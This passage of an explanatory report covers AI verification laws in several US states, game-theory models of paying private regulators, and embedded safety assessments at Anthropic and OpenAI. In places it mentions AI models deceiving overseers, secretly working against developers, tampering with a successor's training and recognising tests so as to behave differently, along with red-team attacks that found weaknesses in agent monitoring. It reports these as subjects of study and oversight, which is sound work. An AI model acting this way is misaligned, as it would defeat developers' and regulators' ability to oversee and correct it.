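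Senator McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the country. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has another year to set the requirements.

### Connecticut, Ohio and Virginia

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) directs the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the measure replaces a similar section of another bill from the same session.

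Each applicant in Connecticut has to name the harms it wants to prevent, propose an acceptable level of risk for each and say how it will measure success. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. Two verifiers could therefore cover the same harm but use different definitions of acceptable risk. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets the acceptable level and every regulator has to meet it.

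A company can present its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the state-approved scope. For example, if an IVO is approved to check a medical chatbot for dangerous advice, its client could use the verification in a suit by a patient whom such advice injured. The company loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. The evidence is never admissible when the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case.

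The department can remove an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then the department should know how many companies have joined, but it is unlikely to know whether verification prevents rare accidents.

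The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers a much bigger reward. If a verified system causes an injury of the type that the IVO checked for, the court would presume that the company is not liable. To overcome this presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require, that serious misconduct by the company led to the injury. The bill's list of such misconduct includes reckless conduct, lying to the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make required corrections, but not ordinary carelessness.

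The bill is also stricter with verifiers than Connecticut's pilot. The Attorney General would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified caused a material harm of the type it was meant to prevent, or if new technology made its methods obsolete, but could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. Members of the council that advises on licences could not own shares in AI companies, except through funds. Fathom testified for the bill in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

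Virginia also considered a licensing scheme. Under the original bill, summarised in VPAP's *SB384* (2026), the state's IT agency would have licensed IVOs. The legislature reduced the bill to a study, and the governor signed it in April 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such licensing is feasible, including whether there are measurable ways to determine how risky an AI system is.

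| | Stage reached | What a verified company gets in a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 version of SB 813 | Replaced by later versions | Presumption that it took reasonable care |
| California, SB 813 as enacted | Law | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut | Pilot from October 2027 | Evidence, for approved harms only |
| Ohio | Bill with committee hearings | Strong presumption that it is not liable |
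| Virginia | Study | Nothing yet |

### Rewards and safety beyond the standard

A generous legal reward attracts companies to verification because it saves them money when their products hurt people. Those savings also give companies less reason to go beyond the verifier's requirements to prevent the remaining harm.

Suppose an AI company would still cause an expected $20 million of harm a year after meeting a verifier's standard. If the company met the standard without getting verified, victims could expect to recover half of that in court. Verification costs $4 million a year. A safeguard that the standard does not require would cost $1 million a year and prevent $4 million of the remaining harm.

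| Invented figures, $ million a year | No legal reward | Evidence in court | Rebuttable presumption | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that victims recover | 50% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Expected damages | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Damages avoided by getting verified | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Damages avoided by the extra safeguard | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a full shield from liability, the company will pay $4 million for verification to avoid $10 million in damages. It then has no legal reason to install the safeguard, because it would not have to pay for the harm the safeguard prevents. The law gives it no reason to do more than the standard requires, so only its conscience or its customers would lead it to address dangers the standard overlooks.

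A presumption that victims can rebut leaves some incentive, but its strength depends on what they must prove. If a victim can win by showing that a careful developer would have installed the safeguard, the company has a good reason to install it. Ohio's bill would allow that argument only if leaving out the safeguard was reckless or broke a promise or requirement. An honest company that did exactly what its IVO asked would be nearly as well protected as under a full shield. The bill does give companies a reason to report new risks to the IVO, because they can lose their protection by hiding them. The IVO could then demand more.

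If verification counts only as evidence, as in California and Connecticut, a verified company can still lose a case because it should have done more. In the example, the $1 million safeguard is worth installing either way, since it would save $1.6 million in damages with verification and $2 million without. But the company does not get verified, because verification would cost $4 million and save only $2 million. It might get verified if customers or insurers also wanted the certificate.

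With these figures, none of the rewards gets the company both to seek verification and to install the extra safeguard. A reward could do both with other figures, but a state does not have to find one. It can require verification and leave liability unchanged, as the federal FRONTIER Act would by making private audits compulsory. The company then pays for the audit because the law requires it, and for the safeguard because victims can still sue.

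A full shield also makes lax verifiers more attractive, because if every licensed verifier confers the same protection, a company saves the most by choosing the one that demands the least. If verification counts only as evidence, a judge or jury can look at how the verifier worked and give a superficial check little weight.

### How to pay a verifier

Even a licensed verifier has to decide how hard to look for problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that decision in a market of 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, where regulators can make either a high or a low effort. The model uses evolutionary game theory, which examines how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

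High effort costs a regulator 1 unit more than low effort because it requires better tools and staff. In the main example, a regulator that makes a high effort catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one that makes a low effort never does. Companies can see their regulator's level of effort before they choose how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are never safe, and the rest are safe only when their regulator makes a high effort.

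The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work develops the capability 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of disaster. If the regulator catches it, the regulator slows it to half the speed of a safe company. Bova and colleagues focus on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if every company did the safety work but competition pushes companies to skip it.

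The government in the model wants regulators to make a high effort but can't observe that effort directly. A flat payment would not help, since a lazy regulator would collect it and save the cost of looking for unsafe companies. Bova and colleagues compare two other arrangements. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays a regulator unless that regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each arrangement when the payment is 1.2 units.

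| How companies behave | Bounty, high effort | Bounty, low effort | Vigilant, high effort | Vigilant, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high effort | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the bounty fails. A regulator that makes a high effort deters its companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent. It would do better to stop looking, but then its companies would cut corners again.

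A bigger bounty doesn't fix this. With a bounty of 3, high effort would earn 0.8 if companies were never safe (60% of 3, minus the cost of 1). Once companies responded by becoming safe, it would again lose 1. In the simulations, regulators settle into low effort and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe.

Vigilant incentives reverse the result in the bottom row. The regulator that makes a high effort keeps its 1.2, pays its cost of 1 and earns 0.2, although it caught nobody. The lazy regulator's companies are unsafe, it misses them, and it loses the payment. For this to work, the payment *g* has to satisfy

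*g* > *c* / (1 − *l*²)

where *c* is the extra cost of high effort and *l* is the chance that low effort catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because companies race in pairs and the regulator must catch both to keep its money. If low effort catches nobody, a payment slightly above 1 is enough. If low effort catches half of unsafe companies, the payment has to exceed 1.33, because lazy regulators are then more likely to keep it by luck.

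The top row shows a remaining weakness. When companies are safe no matter what, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one only 0.2, so regulators in the simulations sometimes relax after a long period of good behaviour, and unsafe companies can return. Vigilant incentives make high effort common but not universal in the dilemma zone.

All of this depends on the government finding out when a regulator has missed unsafe companies, which the model assumes always happens. If the government discovers only a share *d* of these cases, a lazy regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time and earns *g*(1 − *d*) on average, compared with *g* − 1 for a diligent one. Diligence is more profitable only if *g* × *d* is greater than 1. If the payment is 1.2 times the cost of doing the job properly, the government has to discover more than 83% of such cases. If it discovers one in ten, the payment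 has to be more than ten times that cost.

Bova and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor AI companies independently to see whether regulators were meeting their targets. They also warn that a bounty might tempt regulators to invent violations, and would set them against safety staff inside AI companies who could help them. Under vigilant incentives, they add, one miss could put a regulator out of business, which may deter firms from becoming regulators.

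The state schemes do not pay verifiers for vigilance. Verifiers' income would come mainly from the companies they check, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to a regulator they think will judge them favourably. The threat of losing a licence partly offsets this. Ohio's rule is rather like a vigilant incentive, because an IVO could keep earning fees until a model it had verified caused the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. But the state would then learn of the IVO's mistake from an accident. That may be acceptable for minor injuries, which happen often enough to expose a bad verifier. For a catastrophe, the state would need to find the mistake beforehand, for instance by sending a second team to repeat some tests without warning, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

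### Will verifiers compete on leniency?

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators could win business by helping AI companies cheat on the government's goals. They argue that a regulator can't profit from leniency for long if the government checks its clients' results and can take away its licence. This is plausible for frequent harms such as car accidents. But if the risk is that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, a lenient regulator and a strict one could both have a perfect record for ten years.

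The state schemes also give up part of this defence. If verifiers can propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, a company can choose the verifier with the least demanding definition without anyone cheating. Connecticut's department and Ohio's Attorney General could prevent that by rejecting weak proposals, but they would need to be able to tell good proposals from weak ones.

Critics can then ask why a state with the expertise to police verifiers wouldn't use it to regulate AI companies directly and avoid the conflict of interest. Hadfield and Clark reply that policing verifiers is a smaller job, because a government might have to watch 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Competing regulators would also give the government several sources of information, and each would have a reason to report a rival that was winning clients by cheating. The companies' fees would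 cover at least part of the cost of oversight, so oversight would depend less on public budgets.

Licensing verifiers leaves the government with fewer organizations to watch when many companies use a technology, as with hiring software. This advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and has to face the risk of losing them. If five verifiers served five frontier developers, the government would have to watch as many organizations as if it oversaw the developers directly.

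A better reply is that checking a result can take less expertise than producing it. An official who could not design a test for dangerous behaviour can still notice when a verified model behaves dangerously. Private bodies can also pay salaries that most governments cannot. But officials still need the budget and the will to act on what they learn. Hadfield and Clark cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. America's aviation regulator relied on others to do much of the checking, and its own oversight was badly underfunded. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported the problem before the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

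Bova and colleagues used a model to compare a regulatory market with direct government regulation, assuming that the government would be as good as private regulators at detecting unsafe companies. Unlike the market, direct regulation removed all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it did worse overall because it also slowed companies down when the risks were low and society would have preferred faster progress. Private regulators stopped making the effort in those cases because it was not worthwhile for them.

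This result supports markets mainly for moderate risks. Bova and colleagues also find that overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so the market's main advantage in the model matters least for catastrophes. Supporters of private verifiers would have to argue that governments are worse at detection. That is quite possible, but the comparison excludes it by assumption. Bova and colleagues regard the two approaches as complements, because the market depends on government targets and monitoring.

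Hadfield and Clark also worry about too much government intervention. After a well-publicised accident, politicians might start dictating methods to private regulators. Companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a regulator whose authority might not last.

### An industry body under government supervision

Verifiers can compete on leniency only if companies can switch between them. A state could prevent this by requiring every developer to join a single industry body that sets standards and inspects its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, Hadfield and Freedman's example from stockbroking, works this way. Most American brokerages that deal with the public have to join it. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rule changes and can overturn its disciplinary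 decisions.

A brokerage that dislikes its FINRA inspector cannot switch to a more lenient competitor. FINRA's money comes from mandatory member fees, so it does not lose a client when it reaches an unwelcome conclusion. But a single body has no rival to expose its mistakes or develop a better method, which is why Hadfield and Clark wanted a market. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC, which supervised them, examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud.

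American nuclear operators set up a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other operators' plants, inspect and grade each plant. Operators had a strong reason to take part, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. A federal regulator could also shut a plant down. Frontier AI developers share some of this interest in one another's safety, but they compete much more fiercely than electricity companies did and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

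An AI body would also have very few large members. If they provided most of its money and experts, they could write rules that suited their own methods and put newcomers at a disadvantage. Under this arrangement too, government supervisors would need enough technical knowledge to recognise such rules.

Bova and colleagues discuss a looser form of cooperation, in which companies agree on safety rules among themselves and private regulators enforce them. They cite a related model in which such agreements improved safety without holding back low-risk work. Companies would have good reason to agree on rules against dangers that threaten all of them, such as an accident that leads to a public backlash. They would have much less reason to cover harms that fall entirely on other people, and Bova and colleagues say the government has to set the targets for those harms.

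## Voluntary audits at the leading AI companies

California and Connecticut are unlikely to have working verifiers before late 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders inspect their work, although no law requires it. In the most revealing inspection so far, the non-profit METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public could not see most of the key evidence because Anthropic used its right to redact it.

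Many of these inspections are assessments rather than strict audits. METR, for example, estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, without a standard that Anthropic could pass or fail. METR also checked whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold in its safety policy. This was closer to an audit, but Anthropic had written the criteria.

### Moving the assessors inside

Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release. For GPT-5, the testers checked whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with hacking.

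Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks tests of a model's final version come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

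For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

After details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company and see much of what employees see. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

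### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026). Six METR staff would get access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The six resemble those examiners more in their access than in their authority. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, but no law stops Anthropic from ending its arrangement with METR.

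A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, each with a narrower task.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Must get OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, before publishing what employees say |
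| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers only that one run in its first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

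Depending on the task, the assessors can see saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring records. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense when the assessors find that the company's safety claims are wrong, since the company can correct those the same day.

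Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can study at least one unreleased OpenAI model but cannot make their findings about it public. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

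The committee can therefore learn about a danger that the public can't. This is more useful than a report that goes only to managers, provided the committee acts on what it reads. But people outside OpenAI can't tell whether it does, and an unreleased model that attacks other companies' systems could harm them.

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people working for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The pilot will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them. Setting out the claims in advance makes the pilot more like an audit, because evidence can disprove them.

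Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a safety test was rigged may not want to say so if OpenAI has to be involved. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

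Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". The published terms support him, even if he holds a grudge over his dismissal. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the pilots fall short of the promise, but that people should welcome them because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

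### Working for free

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but both companies provide help in kind. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models, and OpenAI pays for the computing power Transluce needs. METR doesn't depend on these companies for its budget. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments within six months, according to its updates.

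This removes the most obvious fault of the client-pays model, since neither group has a fee to lose. But METR can still lose its access, and it can't do much of its work studying the most capable models if their developers shut it out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged this risk, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. In Gujarat, researchers took this kind of influence away from the factories by assigning auditors at random, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs.

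Assessors may also hope to work for the companies they assess, which pay much better than most non-profits. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. He regards Goodfire's assignment as contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair because OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of the work.

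### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's main result came from an investigation that started two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

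METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If it does, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, and a company might lose control of the process or leave everyone else too little time to prepare. The assessment concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a model has a clear goal and someone can check the result.

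Much of the public evidence comes from an index in which Anthropic combines models' scores on many tests. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025, and also analysed the data in other ways.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
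| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's progress sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

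METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If that is right, Anthropic without AI would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

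METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their apparent surprise makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for, though it doesn't make the index more accurate.

### A risk report that understated the speed-up

In August Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, in which it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that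 "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true. But a reader who learned that the figure was below two would probably think Anthropic was some way from the threshold in its safety policy, which is meant to warn that AI has started to accelerate progress dramatically. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

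On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore accepted METR's practical conclusion but not its reading of the data. It may have planned the statement before the report came out, and it had a separate reason to be careful, because securities law lets investors sue over a misleading filing.

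Other inspections led to more ordinary repairs. In March 2026 a METR employee reported that three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents had revealed several new weaknesses. METR and the research group Redwood Research later ran the same kind of test at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. In May METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. Inspections can produce modest changes like these even when no customer is waiting for the result.

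### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not describe certain key measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, or details of the obstacles that might slow progress. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

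Anthropic has a better justification for secrecy than most companies. If METR had published Anthropic's best methods, rivals could have used them to move faster, which is the danger METR was investigating. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

METR had some protection against misuse of this power. It was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, and they can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 1.3 or 3.

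Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Developers often say they are committed to safety, and this check would have shown how much of its scarcest resource Anthropic devotes to safety.

Other people could read the full evidence in confidence, as software buyers already do with SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted summary and give the complete report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report from Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary.

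### How much confidence an audit deserves

Before these arrangements began, Brundage and colleagues proposed the four AI Assurance Levels to tell the public how much it can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, the best current practice in January 2026 |
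| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and cover more of its systems and procedures | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that its models never act without permission when its own staff use them. At the first level, an auditor might test the model and read the developer's summary of past incidents. At the second, the auditor could look through the records and interview the people who run the monitoring. But a deceptive developer could still delete the worst records or leave some models off the list. At the fourth level, the auditor would have to detect this, which nobody yet knows how to do.

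By this description, METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the second level. It covered the company's research as a whole, and METR saw data that no outsider had seen before. But Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should be able to examine how a company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic withdrew that information. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests are closer to the first level, although its access to unreleased models goes further than most earlier testing.

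Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They know better than almost anyone what access an auditor needs, but they also stand to benefit if companies adopt the levels.

Brundage and colleagues expect that companies will need outside incentives to reach the higher levels. They hope that insurers, investors and customers will want reliable evidence before committing money to AI, as corporate software buyers already do with SOC 2. They also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. This is still market pressure, because a developer can decline the contract, but the government initiates it. A developer that already sells to millions of businesses might decide that one more customer is not worth a demanding audit, unless that customer is very large, like the American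 military.

### Models that outrun or recognise the tests

Unlike an audit of a bank's accounts for last year, an audit of an AI model can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. The developer may have changed the model, connected it to new software or put it to a new use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit results to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. METR had a related problem at Anthropic, where models were getting close to the top score on many of the tests, so the tests could no longer show clearly how much better each new model was.

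Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of tests and oversight affects its behaviour. A model can learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. A model that behaves well in the test may then behave differently in ordinary use.

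Assessors who work inside a company can partly get around this by studying what models did during training and in real use, outside staged tests. They can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, so Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect harmful intentions in it. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and donors to fund research into better methods, because access doesn't help auditors who don't know what to look for.

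### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four safety commitments but no dates. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed to a timetable in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

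| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its promises |

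The promises are voluntary, and the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December would meet its deadline even if it then spent a year negotiating over access.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for their controls. Unless the auditors bring their own criteria, they will have little to audit against until February. The companies will write the standards themselves, so they can easily choose ones they already meet, although a company that fails even its own standard has less room to complain that the auditor was unfair.

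OpenAI says its four embedded assessors are part of how it is keeping its promises under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If the White House agrees, a company can satisfy the auditor requirement with a six-week pilot on a subject it chooses. Such a pilot would be much less than an audit of the whole company, but still more than most developers accepted a year earlier.

### Pressure from politics, rivals and staff

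The companies agreed to these inspections without a statute requiring them to, and there is little sign that customers demanded the inspections. Transluce's announcement lists OpenAI, OpenAI's board committee and the public as the audience for its work, but not customers, insurers or lenders.

Several other pressures can explain the change. The Hugging Face attack alarmed the public and gave politicians a concrete example of what could go wrong. Once Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators, OpenAI would have looked less careful without a promise of its own. Companies also need to keep researchers who care about safety, some of whom publicly criticize employers they think have let them down. The White House can also help or hurt all six signatories. Nvidia, for instance, needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China.

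The threat of legislation is probably another motive for voluntary audits. Like the accountants behind FASB and the companies behind TRUSTe, AI developers may hope to prevent government rules, in this case bills that would require audits. OpenAI has supported mandatory audits, so this can't be every company's only motive.

Political pressure can create demand for audits that customers have little reason to pay for. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are studying whether models could escape control, attack outsiders or speed up AI development beyond what society can handle. Voters and officials have a reason to demand this work because they could be among those harmed.

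However, this kind of pressure fades when people lose interest. Altman offered employee-like access in September, when the attack was in the news, and OpenAI announced something narrower two months later. Those who relied on Altman's promise could only complain, because they had no contract that would have let them withhold payment.

### Did investors react?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report. The sale seems a good test of whether investors punish companies for dangerous behaviour, and METR's findings did not deter them. The Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

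It would be wrong to conclude that investors ignored them. Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's actual return on the day with the return they would have expected:

*abnormal return* = *r* − (*a* + *bm*)

Here *r* is the share's return, *m* is the return of the market as a whole, and *a* and *b* describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement predicts a 1% fall, the abnormal return is −2%. Anthropic's shares did not trade on a stock exchange on 5 November, so there was no market price for METR's report to move. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid if METR had found nothing, or if Anthropic had refused to give it access.

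The price also moved sharply afterwards. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune that it fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December it was about 45% above $83, according to another Fortune article. METR's report did not change during those two weeks, so other influences must have been strong enough to hide a moderate effect from the report.

Even a clean measurement would be hard to interpret, because METR's finding is partly good news for shareholders. A company that improves its products twice as fast can expect to earn more. Suppose investors in a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion learn that faster progress will add $50 billion to its value, but also brings a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. That risk costs shareholders about $10 billion, so the company's value should rise by about $40 billion. If the disaster would also do $5 trillion of damage to other people, their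 expected loss is $50 billion. The share price would then rise even though shareholders and outsiders together are $10 billion worse off.

A better test would use companies whose shares already trade. METR's report from early 2026 covered Google and Meta, so researchers could check whether Alphabet's and Meta's share prices moved unusually when it came out. But the report covered four companies at once, and Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that only a very serious safety finding would noticeably move their share prices.

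Contracts would provide clearer evidence than share prices. If an insurer raised a developer's premium after a critical audit, or several large customers moved to a competitor, citing the audit, the developer would know what the finding had cost it. Lenders could also set the cost in advance. Disney's loan specified how much more interest the company would pay if its credit rating fell, and an AI developer's loan could similarly tie the interest rate to the result of a safety audit.

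## Compulsory private audits: Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Later that month, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a stricter national requirement. Under either measure, developers would need audits for catastrophic risks even if no customer, insurer or investor asked for them, but they would still choose and pay their auditors.

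No developer has yet had an audit under either measure, so the best evidence is their wording and the record of older mandates.

### What Illinois will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These terms come from the engrossed text, which is the bill with its amendments included. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same revenue figure for the signed law.

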